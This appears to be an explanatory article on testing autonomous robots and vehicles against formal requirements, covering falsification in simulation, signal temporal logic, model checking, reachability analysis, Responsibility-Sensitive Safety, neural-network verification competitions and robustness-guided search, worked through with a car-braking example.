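# Testing autonomous robots against stated goals and generating counterexamples in simulation

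## Goals, simulations and counterexamples

Autonomous robots, such as self-driving cars, delivery drones and many robot arms, sense their surroundings and act on them without a person deciding each movement. Before these robots work among people, their makers need evidence that they will do their jobs and not hurt anyone. One way to get that evidence starts with writing a requirement, which is a goal stated precisely enough that anyone can tell from a recorded run whether the robot met it. For example, "the car drives considerately" is too vague to be a requirement, but "the car never touches a pedestrian" comes close.

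Once engineers have a requirement, they can look for a counterexample: a run where the robot breaks the requirement, together with the circumstances that produced it. They do much of this searching in simulation. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that real-world trials can be too dangerous during development, and that a mature system may fail extremely rarely. Their survey covers cyber-physical systems, in which software and physical parts interact over time, including aircraft and planetary rovers as well as cars.

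### A car, a pedestrian and two unknowns

A very small case is enough to show the moving parts. A car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead and stands still. The brakes take hold after a delay of t seconds, somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8, and in that time the car covers 15t metres. It then slows at a constant deceleration of a, somewhere between 5 and 8 m/s². Braking from speed v takes v²/2a metres, which is 112.5/a here, so the stopping distance in metres is

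15t + 112.5/a

and the gap left at the end is 30 − 15t − 112.5/a. The requirement is that the gap stays above zero. Since the gap only shrinks while the car moves, the final gap settles the matter. The extreme values give these results:

| Delay t (s) | Deceleration a (m/s²) | Stopping distance (m) | Final gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 | 18.6 | 11.4 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 26.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 27.0 | 3.0 |
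| 0.8 | 5 | 34.5 | −4.5 |

The last row is a counterexample. The car would need another 4.5 m to stop, and it hits the pedestrian at about 6.7 m/s. A tester who started from the best case and changed one value at a time would have missed this, because neither a slow reaction nor a poor surface causes a collision on its own.

### Verification and validation

Verification concerns whether a product was made right, and validation concerns whether it was the right product to make, according to NASA's *Product Validation*. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* explains that verification shows that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements. Validation shows that the product serves its purpose in its intended environment and meets the expectations of customers and other stakeholders.

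A car that kept its gap above zero for every delay and deceleration in the range would pass verification of the braking requirement, but it could still fail validation. For example, if its sensors registered shadows as pedestrians and it braked hard for each one, no passenger would want the car, and the driver behind might run into it.

People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Computer scientists usually reserve "formal verification" for a mathematical proof that a system meets its requirement under all disturbances. Corso and colleagues use "validation" for testing full prototypes in simulated surroundings, but note that many of the same algorithms are used for both verification and validation. Under NASA's definition, much of that testing is verification because it compares runs with a written requirement. A method's name is therefore not a reliable guide to whether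 it is verification or validation. A simulator helps with validation only to the extent that the requirement and the simulated surroundings resemble real use.

Testing a robot against its goals and generating counterexamples both also require a statement of where its makers intend it to work. For vehicles, this is called the operational design domain. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, with a shared method for validating them, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft required manufacturers to describe the domain's geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

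A failure counts only if it occurs inside the car's domain. In the braking example, the domain covers decelerations of 5 to 8 m/s², which excludes ice. At 2 m/s², a plausible figure for an icy street, braking alone would take 56 m, and the car would hit the pedestrian however short its delay. That result would show nothing about how the car performs inside its domain, but it would raise the separate issue of whether the car reliably stays off icy streets.

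### Disturbances, simulators and three tasks

Corso and colleagues describe the problem with a few symbols that fit most of the methods in their survey. A system under test, such as driving software, operates in an environment, such as the road and the people on it. The tester holds both fixed and varies only the disturbances, written x. Stanford AI Lab's plain-language companion to the survey gives sensor noise, the behaviour of other road users and the weather as examples. A simulator f turns the disturbances into a run s, the record of how the situation unfolded, so that s = f(x). The requirement is written ψ (psi), with s ∈ ψ if the run meets it and s ∉ ψ if the run breaks it.

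Testing also uses p(x), the likelihood of the disturbances x in the real environment. Experts can estimate p(x) from judgment, or engineers can fit it to data. The tester may choose any x, however improbable, and then use p(x) to decide how seriously to take the result.

In the braking example, x is the pair (t, a). In realistic tests, x is a sequence over time, which makes the search hard. If the tester sets a pedestrian's forward and sideways acceleration ten times a second in a ten-second street scene, x contains 200 numbers, and trying only two values for each would require about 10⁶⁰ runs. Some methods make the problem smaller by building the sequence one step at a time, which requires a simulator that can start from any state and advance by a single step.

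Corso and colleagues then define three tasks. Falsification is the search for any disturbance that makes the system break the requirement:

find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest likelihood:

maximise p(x) over all x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

Failure probability estimation asks how often the system breaks the requirement when disturbances occur as often as the model p has them occur:

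P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}]

The term in braces equals 1 for a run that breaks the requirement and 0 for a run that meets it, and E is the average over disturbances drawn from p.

The braking example shows how the tasks differ. Setting the gap to zero and rearranging gives the border between success and failure, t = 2 − 7.5/a. At the weakest braking, 5 m/s², every delay of 0.5 s or more ends in a collision. At 6.25 m/s², only the longest delay does, and with stronger braking there are no collisions. The failures fill a small three-sided corner of the rectangle of possible pairs of delay and deceleration. Any point in that corner is enough for falsification. For example, with a delay of 0.7 s and a deceleration of 5.5 m/s², the car needs about a metre more room than it has.

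The most likely failure depends on p. If long delays are much rarer than slippery roads, it lies near a delay of 0.5 s at 5 m/s². If slippery roads are rarer, it moves towards 0.8 s at 6.25 m/s². The failure probability is the share of the total likelihood that falls in the corner. So falsification doesn't need p, but a wrong p makes both the most likely failure and the failure probability unreliable, even when the simulator is perfect.

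The framework has since been included in a textbook, *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026), due out as an e-book in November 2026. The book covers falsification and failure probability estimation alongside reachability, the computation of every state a system could get into. The catalogue entry at Penguin Random House, which distributes the book, lists this common framework first among the book's features.

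### Requirements in signal temporal logic

A goal written in plain English is too imprecise for a computer to check against ten thousand runs. Corso and colleagues prefer a formal language because it reduces ambiguity and a program can evaluate it efficiently on each run. For cyber-physical systems, they single out signal temporal logic, which Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*. A signal here is any quantity recorded over time, such as a speed or a distance. Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018), in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the logic as an extension of an older one for software and digital hardware, with continuous time and comparisons between numbers added.

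Its smallest pieces are those comparisons, for instance gap ≥ 6, which appears in *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (2026). "And" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬) join them together. Three further operators deal with time: "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until", which requires one condition to hold up to the moment another becomes true. Each can carry a time limit. The braking requirement is about as short as a formula gets:

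□ (gap > 0)

An aircraft separation rule in the survey takes a little more. With h for the horizontal and v for the vertical distance between two aircraft, both in feet, it reads

□ ¬(h < 500 ∧ v < 100)

or, in words: at no time are the aircraft both less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. Breaking this rule is a near mid-air collision. The brackets matter a good deal. A careless author who forbade each condition separately would outlaw any two aircraft at the same altitude, even with fifty miles between them.

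A goal that the robot must reach needs "eventually". With g for the distance to the goal in feet, the survey's example is

◇≤100 (g < 10)

which means that at some moment in the next 100 seconds the robot comes within 10 feet of the goal. Operators can also nest. In a later paper the same two authors who introduced the logic give the case of a signal that must, within 600 time units of a trigger, drop below 1 in size and stay there for at least 300. A drone maker could use that pattern to require that the craft steadies itself soon after a gust and then stays steady.

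Software can translate such formulas into monitors, which are programs that check whether a run meets the requirement. Bartocci and colleagues recommend using monitors instead of inspecting simulation records by hand. Many monitors also compute a robustness value, a number that measures how far a run is from breaking the requirement or how badly it has broken it.

### Safety and liveness

Some requirements cannot fail in a simulation. Computer scientists distinguish safety requirements, which forbid something bad, from liveness requirements, which demand that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made this distinction exact. Suppose α is a run so far and β is a way it might continue. A requirement is a safety requirement if every run that breaks it begins with some α after which no β can satisfy the requirement. It is a liveness requirement if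 every α has some β that would satisfy it.

"The gap stays above zero" is a safety requirement, because nothing the car does after a collision can undo it. "The car eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness requirement, because however long the car has been delayed, it may still arrive. Alpern and Schneider proved that every requirement is a combination of one safety and one liveness requirement. For example, "A until B" requires that B eventually becomes true (liveness) and that A does not become false before then (safety).

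A finite part of a run can refute any safety requirement but can never refute a liveness requirement. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Sarac (2023) use this rule to distinguish the two in *Quantitative safety and liveness*. Because every simulation ends, simulation alone cannot show that a car will never arrive. Showing this requires a formal argument, as Corso and colleagues note.

Adding a deadline avoids most of the difficulty. Henzinger (1992) observed in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that requiring something good to happen within a set time has many of the characteristics of a safety property. If the robot has not come near its goal after 100 seconds, no later success can meet the requirement, so the recording is a counterexample. Corso and colleagues accordingly list their 100-second formula among the safety properties. This meaning of "safety" differs from the everyday one, since a rule that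 parcels must arrive on time would also qualify.

If a requirement has no deadline, a monitor needs a convention for judging it when the recording ends. Bartocci and colleagues treat an "eventually" requirement as violated if the required event has not happened by then, and an "always" requirement as met if nothing has gone wrong. A robot can therefore fail or pass only because the tester stopped recording too early. Leaving progress out of the requirements doesn't solve the problem, because a car that never leaves the garage satisfies □ (gap > 0).

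### White-box and black-box testing

The tester's access to the system also limits what a test can establish. White-box methods use the system's internals, such as its equations or code, while black-box methods use only the disturbances the tester supplies as inputs and the outputs that result. Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly, so the same software may be a white box to one method and a black box to another. Systems in between are called gray boxes.

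The border t = 2 − 7.5/a came from white-box reasoning, in which one line of algebra settled infinitely many pairs of delay and deceleration with certainty. A black-box tester of the same car would have to run pairs one by one and would be certain only about those already run. Nobody has such a convenient formula for real driving software. Corso and colleagues wrote in 2020 that provers could handle small neural networks by analysing their weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters were generally too large for this. Black-box testing can also suit firms that keep their designs secret. Stanford AI Lab describes a study of an aircraft collision avoidance system in which the testers could not see the simulator's state and controlled events only through the seed of its random number generator.

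Bartocci and colleagues consider complete formal verification of a cyber-physical system "impossible, if not meaningless", because there is no practically exact model of the world outside the computer. People who favour proof can reply that a simulator is also an inexact model of that world.

### Four views and the questions that divide them

People in that dispute hold four views on how to gather evidence about a robot. Advocates of proof want a mathematical demonstration that no disturbance within the stated limits can break the requirement. Advocates of search want to look for counterexamples in simulation, so that engineers find failures while they can still fix them. Advocates of estimation want a failure probability, because a complex machine will sometimes fail and the public needs to know how often. Others think that each method makes up for weaknesses in the others and that physical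 tests are also necessary. The UN proposal for automated driving leans toward this last view. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists virtual, track and real-world testing together with a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its stated use.

These views part on four questions, and the braking example raises all of them:

- Can anyone state the goal well enough? As written, the requirement treats a stop one centimetre from the pedestrian as a full success.
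- Do simulated failures also happen in the world? The formula assumes constant deceleration and a pedestrian who does not jump back.
- What does it mean to find no failure? A thousand runs on good road surfaces, all above 6.25 m/s², would turn up nothing, although the dangerous corner is still there. Stanford AI Lab counts the confidence that such a result deserves among the open problems of the field.
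- Does a counterexample lead to a repair that helps? Holding the delay below 0.5 s removes every collision from the model, but if engineers achieve this by letting the car brake on weaker evidence, it may start braking for shadows.

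## The case for proving that no failure is possible

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) argue in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* that testing and simulation can reveal errors but cannot show that none remain. A test checks only one run, while a proof based on a model of the robot and its surroundings covers every possible execution of the modelled behaviour, provided that the model is close enough to reality. A proof can also cover many designs at once. For example, a simulation needs a specific top speed, such as 2 m/s, but a proof can leave the top speed as a symbol and hold for all values.

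In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, add a statistical argument. They estimate that the chance of a fatal accident is about one in a million per hour of human driving, and suppose that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Gathering evidence for that rate would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph, and would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

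They don't accept simulated miles as a substitute. A new version of the software might do something odd that confuses human drivers, and a simulator that was accurate for the old version may not reproduce that confusion. Proofs have the same problem, because they also need a model of other drivers.

### Model checking

Model checking is the most direct way to cover every run. Engineers describe the system as a set of states, each recording everything relevant about one moment, and a set of transitions that specify which states can come next. A program then explores them all.

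In a model of a pedestrian crossing, a delivery robot is at the kerb, on the road or on the far side, and the signal shows "walk" or "stop", which makes six states. At each step the signal may change or stay the same. A robot at the kerb enters the road if the signal shows "walk", and a robot on the road reaches the far side one step later. The requirement is that the robot is never on the road while the signal shows "stop".

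The checker begins at (kerb, stop) and lists the states that can follow: (kerb, stop) again, or (kerb, walk). From (kerb, walk) the robot enters the road while the signal either stays or changes, so the next state is (road, walk) or (road, stop). The latter breaks the requirement. The checker halts and returns the path that led there, known as an error trace:

(kerb, stop) → (kerb, walk) → (road, stop)

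This is a counterexample, and nobody had to guess the signal timing that produces it.

Suppose the engineers now make "walk" last at least two steps and let the robot enter only during the first. The signal has three phases (stop, early walk and late walk), so there are nine states. Six of them can be reached from (kerb, stop), and (road, stop) is not one of them. Every transition from those six leads back to one of the six, so the checker has no more states to explore and no run can leave the set. The requirement therefore holds for every run, including infinitely long ones.

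### Abstraction and refinement

Each added robot multiplies the number of states that the checker must explore. Twenty robots at one crossing, each with three possible positions, have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations of positions, not counting the signal's phases. Computer scientists call this state explosion, and their main remedy is abstraction, which groups states together so that the checker has fewer to explore.

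For example, the checker might merge the two walk phases of the repaired signal into one. In the simplified signal, "stop" can follow "walk" at any step, because it can follow the late phase in the detailed model. The old error trace reappears, but it is now spurious. When the checker replays the trace on the detailed model, the robot enters during early walk, and "stop" cannot come next. The checker then separates the two phases again, which removes the trace.

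This loop is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. It continues until the detailed model reproduces a trace when it is replayed, which shows that the failure is real, or until the simplified model contains no failures. In the second case, the detailed model is also correct, because grouping states can add possible runs but never remove any. The method saves work when most of the merged details don't matter and can stay merged.

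### Reachability analysis

A car's position and speed vary continuously, so no program can list its states one by one. Reachability analysis works with whole sets of states instead. In the braking example, it adds the range of distances travelled before the brakes take hold (4.5 to 12 m) to the range afterwards (14.1 to 22.5 m), which gives the worst case of 34.5 m. The requirement therefore fails for a gap of 30 m, but the same arithmetic proves that no delay or deceleration within the given ranges causes a collision if the gap is larger than 34.5 m.

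For most robots, tools have to calculate the set of possible states one short time step at a time, and enlarge it wherever they can't calculate it exactly. The enlarged set, called an over-approximation, contains every state the robot can reach and some that it can't.

Suppose a tool assumes that, during each half-second step, the braking car keeps the speed it had at the start of that step. The tool then calculates a braking distance of 26.25 m instead of 22.5 m, and a worst-case total of 38.25 m. If the pedestrian stands 36 m away, the tool cannot prove the requirement, even though the car always stops in time. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the total falls to 35.25 m and the proof succeeds. A failed proof is therefore not a counterexample, because the calculation may only have been too coarse.

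### Theorem proving for a moving robot

Mitsch and colleagues applied a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument, to a wheeled robot that avoids obstacles. The robot uses the dynamic window algorithm, an established method that discards every combination of speed and turning from which the robot could not stop in time, then picks the best of the rest. The logic they used describes the controller's separate decisions and the continuous motion between them in one model. A theorem in this logic states that if the starting conditions hold, every run of the model satisfies the requirement.

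Their simplest model lets the robot brake at any time, with a deceleration of b. It may accelerate, at a rate of A, only if its distance d from every obstacle satisfies

d > v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

where v is its current speed and ε (epsilon) is the longest time before the controller can make another decision. The first term is the braking distance from the current speed. The rest covers the distance that the robot travels while it accelerates, plus the extra braking distance that its higher speed then requires.

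If A is zero, the right-hand side becomes v²/2b + εv, which is the stopping distance from the braking example, with ε as the delay and b as the deceleration. If the car could be accelerating at 2 m/s² when the pedestrian appears, the worst-case gap it needs rises from 34.5 m to 40.2 m.

The proof depends on an invariant, a condition that stays true throughout every run. Here the invariant is d > v²/2b, which means the robot always has room to brake. Braking reduces the available distance and the required stopping distance by the same amount, so the invariant still holds. The robot accelerates only when the test above ensures that the invariant will hold at the next decision. Every decision therefore preserves the invariant, and by induction it holds for runs of any length. If the controller finds no safe new path, it can brake along the previous one, which is safe by the same argument.

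Moving obstacles complicate the requirement, because they can hit a robot that is standing still. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved several versions of it. Under "passive safety", the robot is never moving when a collision happens. The proof assumes only that obstacles stay below a known top speed V. If the pedestrian may walk towards the car at 2 m/s, the distance the car needs rises from 34.5 m to 42.1 m.

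Passive safety still allows a robot to stop in a dangerous place, such as just around a blind corner. "Passive friendly safety" also requires the robot to leave obstacles enough room to stop, which means making assumptions about their reaction time and brakes. A further version limits the robot's responsibility to the area its sensors cover.

A robot that never moves would satisfy most of these requirements, so the researchers also proved that a robot can reach a waypoint and cross an intersection. The intersection proof assumes that crossing traffic keeps moving, because no controller can get a robot past someone who blocks the road forever.

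### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use similar mathematics for road traffic. Because a car surrounded by others on a highway cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it, they require only that a car never cause a collision. Their rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), formalise five pieces of common sense: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

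The first rule becomes a minimum following distance:

d_min = [ v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / 2a_min − v_f² / 2a_max ]₊

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at no more than a_accel during that time, then brakes at no less than a_min. The front car brakes at no more than a_max. The small plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. If the front car is stationary, the last term is zero and the formula equals the condition that Mitsch and colleagues proved for stationary obstacles.

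When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must brake at a_min or harder after its response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front.

The guarantee holds only if other drivers behave as assumed. Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s. The rear car takes 0.8 seconds to respond, may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 5 m/s² or more. If the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², the required distance is 26.1 m. If it actually brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car needs 2.8 m more than that and hits it. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would remove this risk but increase the required distance to 40.2 m.

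Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to set the values. The theorem therefore leaves part of the safety question to a public decision about how much bad driving a robot must allow for. They also assume in this simple case that the front car does not reverse.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS more as a way to break safety down into conditions that engineers can check than as a way to drive. Because the rules do not depend on how a car's software works, other researchers can examine them separately. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked proof, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that the car-following rule prevents collisions. The paper also translates the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, and tests for disagreements between the model and a simulated car.

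### Checking a manoeuvre before the car makes it

A proof completed during design must cover every situation the car could meet. *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020), from Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich, describes a method that does part of the proof while the car is driving. Each time the car plans a manoeuvre, a program computes everywhere that other road users could legally reach over the next few seconds. It then checks that the car's path stays clear of those areas, and that a fallback path from the end of the manoeuvre leads to a safe stop. If the check fails or takes too long, the car follows the last fallback that passed.

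This check needs far less computation, because the program considers only the traffic present. The planner can also be as complicated as its designers like, since the car carries out only the plans that pass. However, the set of legal behaviours again rests on an assumption about people, and someone has to turn traffic law into formulas. If the set is too broad, few of the car's possible manoeuvres will pass.

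### How far proofs about neural networks reach

Many robots now use neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by an engineer. A common type of network consists of layers of units called neurons, each of which outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs. For any one pattern of active (nonzero) and inactive neurons, the network is a linear formula. The difficulty is that 300 neurons could have as many as 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰.

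Leading tools therefore use the idea behind reachability analysis. They push a range of inputs through the neural network layer by layer, calculate a range that must contain every output, and split the problem into smaller cases if that range is too wide to show whether the requirement is met.

The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers wrote ten requirements for these networks, and those requirements yield 186 problems. The first attempts to solve them took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers now allow 116 seconds per problem.

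The largest network in that competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, about ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The verification problems for it range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 at once. The organisers evidently consider a network this large worth attempting, but tools can't necessarily prove every requirement on it.

Proof tools can also contain errors. The competition includes problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so any tool that reports a proof for one of them has a bug. A wrong answer loses 150 points, while a correct one earns 10.

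These contests mostly check whether a network by itself can produce a certain output from a given set of inputs. A robot has to be checked as a closed loop, in which the network's output moves the machine and the machine's new position becomes the next input. Small errors in the over-approximation then grow at every step. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compared four tools on 12 such systems. The results below come from CORA, a tool that Althoff's group develops.

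| System | Controller network | Time covered | CORA's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 5 s | Proved in 3 s |
| Quadrotor drone reaching a set height | 3 hidden layers of 64 neurons | 5 s | Proved in 33 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 2 hidden layers of 64 neurons | 6 s | Proved in 412 s |
| Same robot, trained on sets of inputs | 2 hidden layers of 64 neurons | 6 s | Proved in 2 s |
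| Docking spacecraft | 2 hidden layers of 256 neurons | 40 s | Unknown after 95 s |

The quadrotor result is substantial, since the model has 12 state variables and the drone may start anywhere within 0.4 m of the central position in each direction. But the proof covers only five seconds of flight. For the spacecraft, simulated runs looked stable, but the over-approximation grew until it was useless. Results from the two obstacle-avoiding robots suggest a partial remedy, since training the network with verification in mind made the proof about 180 times faster. CORA also found counterexamples on other systems, including a simple model of an aeroplane, so an attempted proof can also serve as a search for counterexamples.

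Sasaki and colleagues themselves say that verification does not yet work for the very large networks used in many real applications. Deciding whether a network meets its requirement is NP-complete, so no known method avoids enormous running times on the hardest cases.

### Objections from size and from missing parts of the world

Advocates of proof can answer the common objection about state explosion by arguing that abstraction and symbolic reasoning avoid listing most states, and that more computers help with the rest. *Simulation Based Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Nazaria, 2018) describes a method that generates every relevant sequence of disturbances from a formal description and simulates them all. On 64 eight-core machines, this took about 27 hours, while running the sequences one after another would have taken more than 200 days. Nazaria notes that the result is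 exhaustive only if the description includes every relevant scenario.

A more serious objection is that proofs tend to leave out whatever is hardest to model, especially cameras and people. The condition d > v²/2b assumes the distance to the obstacle is known. Mitsch and colleagues extend their proofs to sensors with a bounded error, but a camera that misses a pedestrian entirely has no useful bound on its error.

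Some researchers try to include the camera in the proof. In one benchmark from the 2025 competition, a network steers a taxiing aircraft using images. The benchmark's designers replaced the camera with a second network, which generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A proof about the combined networks covers every image that the second network can generate, but a real camera may record something else, such as glare or a vehicle that was absent from the training images.

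Assumptions about people cause a similar difficulty. Another benchmark in the 2026 comparison models an aircraft whose pilot receives advice about climbing or descending but has some freedom in how hard to accelerate. In one case, the aircraft was descending at 22.5 feet per second towards another aircraft. CORA proved that the two would stay more than 100 feet apart vertically during the next ten seconds if the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations. With the same networks, CORA found a violation when the pilot always chose the worst permitted acceleration.

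Advocates reply that software can check the assumptions while the robot operates. This software, called a runtime monitor, compares sensor measurements with what the model allows, for instance by checking whether an obstacle is moving faster than V. Mitsch and colleagues derive such monitors from their proofs, and suggest using the proved conditions to check the decisions of unproved planners. If a decision fails the check, a simple, proved controller takes over and brakes. Engineers then need to prove the correctness of only the monitor and the fallback controller, which are much smaller than the planner.

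A monitor with a fallback deals well with complexity in the planner, but less well with errors in the model. If the pedestrian in the braking example stands 35 m away, the car will stop in time according to the proof. Suppose the road is slicker than the model allows and the car decelerates at only 4 m/s². A monitor can detect this once braking starts, but by then the fallback can only use the same brakes. With a 0.8-second delay before braking, the car hits the pedestrian at about 6.4 m/s. A monitor that relies on the same camera as the planner also cannot react to a pedestrian the camera missed. Monitors help most when the warning comes early and the fallback does not depend on the part that failed.

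### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this scheme from robots to AI in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that certifies that the AI system meets the specification within the model. The certificate could be a full proof or a bound on the probability of harm. Critics such as Andrew Dickson (*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, 2024) reply that such proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, and that nobody has models of people and societies accurate enough to support strong guarantees. The braking proof needed two measurable quantities and still depended on the state of the road. A general-purpose AI system would need a model of everything its actions might affect, and a definition of harm that applies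 throughout that model.

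## The case for searching for failures in simulation

Advocates of search point out that proof tools cannot handle some systems, such as the spacecraft controller that CORA could not handle. A self-driving car may run far larger networks alongside maps, camera software and planning code, but anyone with a simulator can run the software and see what it does. Corso and colleagues conclude that black-box testing is often "the only feasible option for large complex systems".

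Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, add that verification is undecidable for many practical systems, meaning no program can settle every case, however long it runs. They accept weaker guarantees in exchange for methods that work on more systems.

A successful search produces a concrete failure that engineers can replay to look for the moment when things went wrong. They know the failure isn't an artifact of over-approximation. One collision is enough to refute the claim that the software always avoids collisions in the simulator.

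### Robustness values

The simplest search tries disturbances at random and records only whether each run met the requirement. That throws away useful information, because a car that stops 10 cm from a pedestrian came much closer to failure than one that stops 10 m away. A robustness value also records how close the run came to failure, and is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it did not.

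Software calculates the value from the formula, starting with the comparisons and working outwards:

| Part of the requirement | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| x > c | x − c |
| x < c | c − x |
| not A | the value of A with its sign changed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
| always A | the smallest value of A over the period |
| eventually A | the largest value of A over the period |

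"And" takes the value of the condition with less margin, because both conditions must hold. "Always" applies "and" across every moment, so it takes the smallest value over time, while "eventually" applies "or" and takes the largest. For "A until B", the program considers each moment at which B could become true and takes the smaller of B's value then and A's lowest value up to then. It keeps the largest of these results.

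For the braking requirement, □ (gap > 0), the robustness value is the smallest gap during the run, which is the final gap. A delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 7 m/s² give a value of about +6.4 m, 0.7 s and 6 m/s² give +0.75 m, and 0.8 s and 5 m/s² give −4.5 m. To obtain negative values, the simulation has to let the car continue through the pedestrian and record how far past that point it stops. If the simulation ended at impact, every collision would have a value of zero, however severe.

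Suppose two aircraft subject to the separation rule □ ¬(h < 500 ∧ v < 100) are 800 feet apart horizontally (h) and 60 feet apart vertically (v). The condition h < 500 has the value 500 − 800 = −300, and v < 100 has the value 100 − 60 = 40. "And" (∧) takes the smaller value, −300, and "not" (¬) reverses its sign to give +300, so the aircraft are 300 feet from breaking the rule at that moment. "Always" (□) then takes the lowest such value over the whole flight.

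### Following the numbers down

Robustness values turn falsification into an optimisation problem: find the disturbances with the lowest value, and stop as soon as the value falls below zero. A very simple search of the braking example changes the delay by 0.1 s or the deceleration by 0.5 m/s² and keeps a change only if the value falls:

| Run | Delay (s) | Deceleration (m/s²) | Robustness (m) | Decision |
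|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 6.43 | Start here |
| 2 | 0.6 | 7.0 | 4.93 | Keep |
| 3 | 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.00 | Reject |
| 4 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.69 | Keep |
| 5 | 0.7 | 6.5 | 2.19 | Keep |
| 6 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.75 | Keep |
| 7 | 0.7 | 5.5 | −0.95 | Counterexample |

Random sampling would do nearly as well here. About 11.6% of the possible pairs lead to a collision, so a tester drawing pairs uniformly at random would need about nine runs on average to find one. Guided search helps more when failures are rare. If the pedestrian stands 34 m away instead of 30 m, only about one pair in 800 leads to a collision, but the step-by-step search would still need just seven successful steps from the same starting point, plus a few rejected ones.

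### Search methods and when they suit

Random sampling works well when the simulator is fast and failures are common. The runs are independent, so many computers can do them in parallel, and the method requires no assumptions about the system. It is also the baseline that more sophisticated methods should beat.

The search in the table can get stuck. Suppose the car swerves when it cannot stop in time. Worse brakes might then lead to a safe swerve, and a search that accepts only improvements would never get past that region to a failure on the other side. To get past such regions, simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse result. If a change raises the robustness value by Δ, the search accepts it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls over time. The search accepts a change that is 1.5 m worse about 22% of the time at a temperature of 1 m, but only about three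 times in ten million at 0.1 m. This method suits simulators that are fast enough to run hundreds or thousands of times in sequence.

The cross-entropy method draws a batch of perhaps 100 sets of disturbances from a probability distribution, keeps the ten with the lowest robustness values, adjusts the distribution to resemble those ten, and draws again. With the pedestrian at 34 m, the ten kept from the first batch would come roughly from the corner that was dangerous at 30 m. About one pair in 90 in that corner leads to a collision, compared with one in 800 overall. The method suits testers who can run many simulations at once, and it shows them a region of failures rather than a single failure. It works less well if failures lie in several separate regions, because the distribution may settle on one of them.

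If each simulation takes minutes or hours, it is worth spending more time choosing which one to run. Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to build a statistical model that predicts the robustness value for untried disturbances and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then picks a disturbance with a low predicted value, high uncertainty, or both. The method works best with only a few disturbance variables, since a reliable model of 200 variables would need very many runs.

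Other methods search a fast imitation of the simulator, called a surrogate. The program replays any failure it finds in the full simulator. If the failure does not appear there, the program adds the new run to its data and improves the surrogate. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement uses the same loop, but a surrogate can leave out behaviour that the full system has, so finding no failures in the surrogate does not prove that the full system has none.

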